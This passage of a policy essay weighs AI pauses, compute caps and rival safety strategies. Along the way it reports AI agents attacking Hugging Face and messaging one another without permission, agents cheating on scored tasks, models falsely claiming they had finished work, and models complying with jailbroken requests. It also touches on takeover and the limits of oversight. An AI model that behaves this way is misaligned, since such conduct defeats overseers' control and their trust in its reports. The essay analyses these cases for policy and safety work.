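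But counting future people doesn't justify waiting for certainty. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Carlsmith similarly criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a restriction. He thinks a well-coordinated world would wait at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but would keep weighing the benefits of waiting another year against the downsides.

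Delay would hurt old, sick and poor people most, because they have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence and the least to lose. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. But few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and when Bostrom accounts for this caution, the best delays get longer.

Some of the lost benefits could come from other kinds of AI. The MIRI draft exempts medical research and other specific applications, and people could keep using existing models. Carlsmith expects such tools to provide fewer of superintelligence's benefits than their advocates hope. But Bostrom estimates that if a breakthrough slowed ageing-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than ten years does now.

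Bostrom advises moving quickly until developers can build a superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because researchers could study the real system. If confining the system is as unreliable as Scher and colleagues fear, the pause would come too late.

### Overhang

Like a limit on pretraining loss, a pause could create an overhang of unused methods, and also of unused chips. When the pause ended, AI capabilities would jump, and people would have had no chance to learn from the intermediate models.

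Suppose that effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from larger training runs and threefold from better methods. If a ban on large runs lasts T years, and the stock of chips and methods that developers could use afterwards grows by a factor h each year in the meantime, then the lasting delay is

T × (1 − ln h / ln 15)

For a two-year pause, this gives:

| What keeps growing during the pause | Jump in effective compute at the end | Lasting delay |
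|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 225-fold | None |
| Chips only | 25-fold | 10 months |
| Methods only | 9-fold | 14 months |
| Neither | None | 2 years |

The top row is the worst case. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and researchers would find fewer methods if they couldn't test them at scale. The new, larger training runs would also take months. One comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress after a slowdown might catch up only partly and gradually. In that case, powerful AI would still arrive later than without a slowdown, but people would have less time with the models just before it.

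That could be a bad exchange if the last models before superintelligence are the most useful for safety research. In the third row of the table, developers gain 14 months overall but skip about ten months of ordinary progress. Two years of good alignment research during the pause might be worth more than ten months with slightly stronger models, but developers would not be better off if they only waited for the ban to end.

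Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chips and research along with training, or by lifting the limits in steps. Instead of one long pause followed by a return to racing, Carlsmith prefers requiring developers to show that each new level of capability is safe before they move to the next. Under such rules, an overhang would make the next level easier to reach, but developers would still have to show that their current level was safe before moving on.

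Critics also use the overhang argument to justify speeding AI up now, so that less progress accumulates. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that people use "overhang" too vaguely, and that anyone who wants to advance AI for the sake of safety needs overwhelmingly convincing arguments. This is reasonable, because acceleration certainly leaves less time, and the jump it is meant to avoid might be small.

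### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. On each planned launch date, the immediate danger would seem more important than benefits that could wait a little longer. Because the decision-makers would tend not to be very old or ill, each generation of them might sensibly prefer to wait, even as others died.

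Limits on AI are more likely to last too long under a worldwide agreement than a national one, because no country would be free to continue development. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues there is a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that anyone could enforce the limits indefinitely. The limits could also last too long in countries that obeyed them and fail elsewhere.

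### Power over chips and people

A government that decided who could use AI chips would control something much of the economy depends on. It could deny computing power to its opponents, or use its monitoring of researchers to silence them. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that severe controls are probably more dangerous than the risks they are meant to prevent, because they could help a ruler stay in power forever. thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the American government on AI chip exports, still supports some export controls and checks on customers.

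thedavidsj argues that inspectors can't find out what an AI chip is doing without looking at its users' work, because the chip is itself the general-purpose tool. Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium, but thedavidsj objects that inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. After months of looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses of chips, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one.

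Cankaya's proposed system, if it works, would partly answer this objection, because inspectors would normally see only a verdict on each sample. The MIRI draft would also leave anyone with 16 or fewer H100s alone. Restrictions on research are harder to defend. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out all secret research much more frightening than monitoring chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the treaty they propose, but argue that an unrestricted race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty would give governments time to prepare for this. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues would define the new powers narrowly, share control among countries and make the system transparent.

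Their reply is strong if someone could soon build a superintelligence and control it. It is weaker for people who expect several companies to keep pace with each other, because no single group would then gain such power. It also fits poorly with MIRI's main argument for the treaty, which is that it would prevent a takeover by AI. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the few people who build it won't rule anyone for long.

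Carlsmith thinks the danger of centralising AI development depends on who enforces the limits. The policy writer Dean Ball seems to argue that restraint would centralise development because people have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Carlsmith replies that a national regulator can approve a company's plans without building anything itself, as the FAA does with aircraft, and the companies can go on competing.

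Approving new models is harder when rival states must agree. If an American company seeks international approval for a model, the evidence that it is safe may reveal the company's best methods, and Chinese members of the review body could pass them to a secret project at home. The United States could refuse to share the evidence, but then nobody could approve the model. Sharing everything would end the American lead and might in effect merge the two countries' projects. A single country could instead impose its own rules on everyone else, but that would concentrate power even more.

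A pause wouldn't necessarily give people time to solve the concentration of power. Carlsmith notes that this problem could easily get worse during a pause, whereas technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

A cap on training could also protect leading companies from competition. If they could keep selling models trained before the cap, new competitors would struggle to match those models legally. The many powerful models whose weights are already public would reduce this advantage, though they wouldn't help anyone compete with the best private models.

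### When only careful developers stop

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* points out that a voluntary pause can affect only organisations that already worry about AI risk. The others continue, so the developers left at the frontier are less careful on average. A government ban avoids this problem within one country, but work may move abroad or underground.

The algorithmic progress that weakens a compute cap would also help a much smaller project catch up with developers who had stopped. Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years if algorithms improved roughly threefold a year. If they improved sixfold a year, it would take about 15 months. However, the project might have to discover the new methods itself, and progress would probably slow if the leading companies stopped looking for them.

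The harm also depends on how much more dangerous the remaining developers are. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country that builds superintelligence first causes extinction with a probability of 50%, while its less careful rival would do so with a probability of 60%. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. If the first country stops and there is a chance q that its rival will stop too, the risk is

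10q + 60(1 − q) percent

This is below 50% when q is more than 20%. On these figures, a country that cared only about avoiding extinction should stop even if its rival would probably carry on. But the country might also care about who would rule the world afterwards. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety dismiss this worry too often. In his view, a democracy could lose its lead by regulating its own companies, giving rivals time to catch up or sharing secrets.

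A leading developer can avoid some of these problems by slowing down only until its nearest rival catches up. Bostrom found this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself. But he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and estimated any lead at a few months.

### Financial losses

AI companies and their suppliers have made investments that will pay off only if demand for computing keeps growing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by an analyst who opposes American efforts to limit China's access to AI chips, says these controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. The analyst expects smaller research budgets to hold back affected companies, including Nvidia, ASML and Samsung, for a decade, and also blames the controls for Chinese retaliation over rare earths and for blocking cooperation on AI safety.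 A jointly agreed limit might avoid the retaliation, but it would reduce chip sales in every country instead of one.

The loss from a worldwide halt is harder to estimate. Cuofano attributes 21.3 million H100-equivalents to the major technology companies, which would have cost about $670 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The companies probably paid less, since newer chips provide more computing per dollar, but the estimate excludes buildings and power supplies. Cankaya hopes to keep monitoring equipment below 10% of the hardware's cost, which on these figures would mean spending up to $67 billion.

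Most of these chips would still be useful if companies could run existing models on them. In Dean and Larsen's example of a cap on research, customers get about two and a half times as much compute as before. If companies could sell it all, their revenue would rise as long as prices fell by less than 60%. But revenue from old models might not last, because competitors could gradually match them.

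Shareholders would suffer first, because share prices depend on expected profits and could fall as soon as a government announced a halt. Lenders would lose money if data centre owners couldn't repay their debts, and construction workers would lose jobs even if no existing data centre closed. Governments could reduce these losses by buying surplus chips at taxpayers' expense. They could also give investors years of notice, but developers would then have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the limits began.

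Bostrom fears that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic. If people came to see the economy as a contest over fixed resources, they might cooperate less on other problems, including AI safety.

### Backlash and bad rules

A pause that came too early could make later ones harder. If nothing terrible happened, many people would conclude that the danger had never been real. Supporters would struggle to disprove this, because a pause that prevented a catastrophe could look just like one that was never needed. Warnings that governments ignored would also lose credibility if no catastrophe followed.

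Bostrom also thinks governments might write rules that burden harmless uses of AI without reducing the main risks. Safety staff would then spend their time on paperwork. The campaign for restriction might turn some supporters to violence, or unite companies and officials against safety researchers, who could lose funding and influence. Carlsmith also worries about backlash but still thinks serious work on restraint is worthwhile, including preparing for limits that governments might need later.

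Bostrom thinks even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do some good, because governments that rejected one might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

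## Restriction compared with other safeguards

Restriction is worth its drawbacks only if it protects people better than other safeguards would, or gives those safeguards time to work. Some people would make it the main safeguard, some would use it to help safety researchers keep up with AI development, and others would avoid it. The table lists six strategies, each based on a different assumption.

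| Main safeguard | What has to be true | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | States can enforce a ban for as long as safety research takes | A covert project or a broken treaty leads to superintelligence, perhaps after little safety work |
| Pacing | A few years' work on current models is enough, and companies keep to the limits | Developers reach dangerous capabilities slightly later but are no better prepared |
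| Restraint, safety research and risk evaluation together | Evaluators can tell when to stop and when to continue | Evaluators approve a dangerous model |
| AI systems that solve alignment | People can check the systems' research well enough | Developers trust a misaligned model because the evidence looks convincing |
| A democratic lead | The leading country gets far ahead and spends some of its lead on safety | The race speeds up and becomes harder to stop |
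| Resilience | Harm comes gradually enough for society's defences to adapt | One system overwhelms many defences at once |

### Prohibition until safety is shown

MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group ControlAI want governments to ban superintelligence first and consider building it only once it is safe. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who now leads ControlAI, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot, meaning an accident that reveals a danger without killing everyone. The best argument for banning first is that it puts the burden of proof on developers. If nobody can yet judge whether a superintelligence is safe, a rule that allows development until someone proves danger could let developers build a dangerous one.

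Someone still has to use the time that a restriction provides. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use it to enhance human intelligence, because they think even today's best researchers aren't clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it involves biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the technology, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Simulating human brains on computers could speed up the last stage, but Carlsmith thinks this is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on such simulation. Enhanced people might also seek power.

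This strategy needs a much longer ban than a strategy meant to gain a few years. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. This shows what frightened governments can do, but the Allies were fighting an enemy they could see.

If a ban collapsed after five years and researchers had stopped working on alignment during it, developers would resume knowing little more about safety than before. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who want people concerned about AI safety to work only on restriction. He thinks technical work could help with or without a ban. Yudkowsky himself has supported some research into how models work internally.

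### Pacing to gain time for alignment research

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because he didn't know what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing such behaviour. By September 2026, he thought current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

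He also had two new reasons to hurry. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made him fear what an equally misaligned but more capable group could do.

Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Elon Musk responded that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Neither remark committed a company to a limit.

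In his second essay, Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, and that the right choices could make them very small. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Until then, he hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because they attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too, and that even its own safety standards are woefully inadequate. Karpf expects technology companies to do whatever is most profitable, and so to change their behaviour only if regulation changes what is profitable.

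The proposed measures may also gain too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the waiting period Amodei proposes before new models are used in AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain.

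These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty. But even if the true delays were twice as long, a waiting period would gain less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The rest of that time would have to come from his proposed limits on capability or from an international agreement.

Häggström compares pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, instead of stopping, when driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing down helps a driver who can see the edge in time, so how well pacing works depends on how well developers can recognise danger.

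### Restraint beside safety research and risk evaluation

Carlsmith treats capability restraint, the ability to slow or redirect development when safety requires it, as one of three factors that safe development of advanced AI depends on. The other two are safety progress, which is the ability to develop each new level of capability safely, and risk evaluation, which is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is.

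Restriction, safety research and evaluation affect one another. Suppose companies build a new generation of models every six months but need nine months to make each one safe. They can wait an extra three months each time, or find methods that cut the safety work to six months. If evaluators wrongly conclude that six months is already enough, the companies will probably do neither.

Carlsmith's first priority for restraint is "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI down if evidence shows they must. This should appeal even to people who don't yet want to slow down. He also challenges opponents of restraint who accept that AI might realistically kill everyone. He argues that their plan amounts to dying in any scenario where survival requires a slowdown.

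Carlsmith prefers step-by-step approval of new models to a single long ban, partly because he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a ban with no way to approve safe models. Approval standards might loosen if forbidden projects were catching up, since requiring approved models to be very safe is less useful when a careless rival is about to build a dangerous one. This flexibility is sensible in principle, but it would give every developer a reason to exaggerate the threat from rivals.

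A company can also show restraint on its own, by slowing down until rivals catch up or by dropping out of the race and publishing safety research for everyone. Carlsmith thinks this can easily fall short, because the other companies continue.

### Letting AI systems do alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, using 20% of the compute the company had secured. The plan was to build AI systems that could do much of the research. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, an early commentary, welcomed the resources but doubted that the plan made the hard parts any easier. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. The idea of using AI to do alignment research survived because, as Carlsmith points out, human alignment researchers are scarce and slow.

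There is now some evidence that automated alignment research works for well-understood problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in a small open model, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on the model. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. Separate software scored the results on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

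For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, and the researchers $150.

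The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could learn from failed attempts and the researchers couldn't. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, some of which were probably raised by luck. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those cases. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. The experiment therefore shows that AI can find useful fixes cheaply when people already know how to measure success.

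Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important safety judgements have to rest on indirect evidence. Nobody can safely put a superintelligence where it could cause a catastrophe and watch what happens, so researchers have to decide how much the indirect evidence proves.

Combining that evidence is difficult. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

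0.2^5 = 0.032%

or about one in 3,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that a shared mistake makes every test useless, the chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that human reviewers don't notice.

The behavior of current models is a reason for caution. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of samples that it had finished. Such behavior is relatively easy to catch, unlike an error in an argument about how a future model will behave.

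Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly that humans at their current level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all. The usual reply is that researchers can first make a modest AI researcher safe, then use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible enough to be a better bet than enhancing human intelligence. The stepwise approach answers the objection for the first few steps, which humans can check, but an unnoticed error could pass from one generation to the next. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the checks, though neither is ready. Researchers could train agents on tasks with clear answers and study whether the skill carries over, or break hard judgements into pieces that people can assess.

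### Keeping a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei called for pacing, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and disrupted distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also fears that the Chinese government would use advanced AI for repression and military advantage.

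Anthropic supports the safety argument with figures on Chinese developers. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In one US government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The United States has a large advantage in hardware. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic puts the current American lead in models at "several months" or more, and blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation for keeping it that small. Closing those routes might lengthen the lead, but an advantage in chips doesn't automatically produce an equal advantage in models.

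A lead over competitors improves safety only if the leading developer uses the extra time to work on safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control and then pause to work on alignment, but will probably have a lead of less than a month. An 18-month American lead over China would not help Anthropic slow down if OpenAI were one month behind. The strategy therefore needs limits on American companies as well as Chinese ones.

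It could also make an agreement with China harder. Anthropic believes a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. The Chinese government might instead see safety talks as a way to keep China behind. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

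### Building resilience instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would avoid most restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will probably develop much as earlier technologies did. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects its transformative effects to take decades. They accept that they could be wrong, but think drastic action to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

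Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can withstand accidents and attacks, whoever causes them. One example is repairing software before criminals find its weaknesses. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Unlike limits on who can build AI, defences like this don't depend on finding every dangerous developer. Narayanan and Kapoor call such limits brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

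That criticism comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which also considers why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires better policymaking across many parts of society, and officials find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience to restriction, but they warn that if governments don't invest heavily in it, they will have to resort to extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective, which would make restriction more likely.

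People who see AI as a normal technology also share some ground with people who fear superintelligence. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by people from both camps, says AI will remain a largely normal technology until someone builds a strong form of general AI. Both sides expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the strong form will arrive and what will happen then.

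AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that caution will slow AI's spread in high-stakes work. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok spent hours calling itself "MechaHitler", yet millions of people kept asking it factual questions once it was back online. Answering questions is less risky than running a hospital, so the example shows only that some people adopt flawed AI quickly. AI companies are a better counterexample, because their agents already do much of the research and the attack on Hugging Face came from models that no customer had adopted.

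Resilience is most convincing as a safeguard against dangers that Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive anyway, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons. Defences against a superintelligence would have to withstand an opponent more capable than the people who designed them.

### How useful extra time would be

The value of a delay depends on what limits alignment research. Some steps can't begin until earlier ones have finished, while other work would go faster with more researchers. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a 2025 essay, discusses whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that can't be split among more people.

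Suppose that alignment needs S years of steps that must follow one another, plus 10,000 years of individual work that researchers can divide among themselves. With 1,000 researchers, it would take

S + 10,000/1,000 = S + 10 years

AI agents that did the work of 100,000 researchers would reduce the total from S + 10 years to S + 0.1 years, where S is the time taken by the sequential steps. If S were one year, the total would fall from 11 years to just over one, and a delay of a year or two would be enough. If S were 15 years, the total would fall only from 25 years to about 15. Agents might also shorten the sequential steps by thinking faster, but long experiments and human review would still take time.

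Nobody knows S, and the recent evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that agents could reduce familiar faults within hours. Some experts have also become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Lifland also doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

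The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than changes in expert opinion, because it exposed a specific failure. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months before recognising that they could message one another. To find the problem, its researchers needed better monitoring and time to examine the models they had, not a more capable model. Outside evaluators also need time to repeat a company's tests, and legislators need time to write rules.

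Researchers need more capable models to study behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Amodei made this point about 2023, but it also weakens his case for pacing now. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may also be too weak for learning about superintelligence. His best reply would be that today's agents already deceive people and cooperate against instructions, so researchers can at least study early forms of the behaviour they fear.

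The first years of a delay would probably help most, because researchers would do the easiest useful work first. Carlsmith thinks this makes a pause of a few years valuable even if states can't sustain a longer one.

### Where the strategies combine and conflict

Pacing fits well with automated alignment research, since companies could move compute from building the next model to making the current one safer. It would also give governments time to build resilience and software developers more time to repair weaknesses before more capable models help attackers find them.

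Even a strict compute cap would allow some automated alignment research. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each method trained for about half an hour on an H200, a chip with roughly the same peak speed as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, one attempt takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, and 150 attempts take about 10^20, a hundredth of the MIRI draft's approval threshold for a single run. The agents ran on an existing model, which the draft would also allow.

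Restrictions on research are harder to reconcile with this strategy. Scher has suggested keeping AI models bad at AI research, but an agent that can invent training methods to reduce deception could probably invent others to increase capability. Governments would have to give up most automated alignment research or allow it only in data centres where inspectors could see what the agents were working on.

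The plans also conflict over China. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, depends on the United States and China acting together. The United States could start with export controls and offer to relax them in return for inspections, but it couldn't both promise its own companies a lasting lead and offer China equal terms.

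The hardest conflict is over whether to train the next model in order to study it, as Amodei would but Scher and colleagues would not. Training it only for research would not resolve this, since training itself can be risky. OpenAI's agents, for example, began communicating without permission during training. Developers could reduce the risk by first learning all they can from existing models, then training a slightly more capable one in strict isolation.

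Researchers could also use existing models to test whether such steps are predictable. One group could study an older model and forecast how a newer one would behave, without seeing any results from the newer model. If the forecasts regularly missed dangerous behaviour, that would be a strong reason not to train the next model just to find out what it does.
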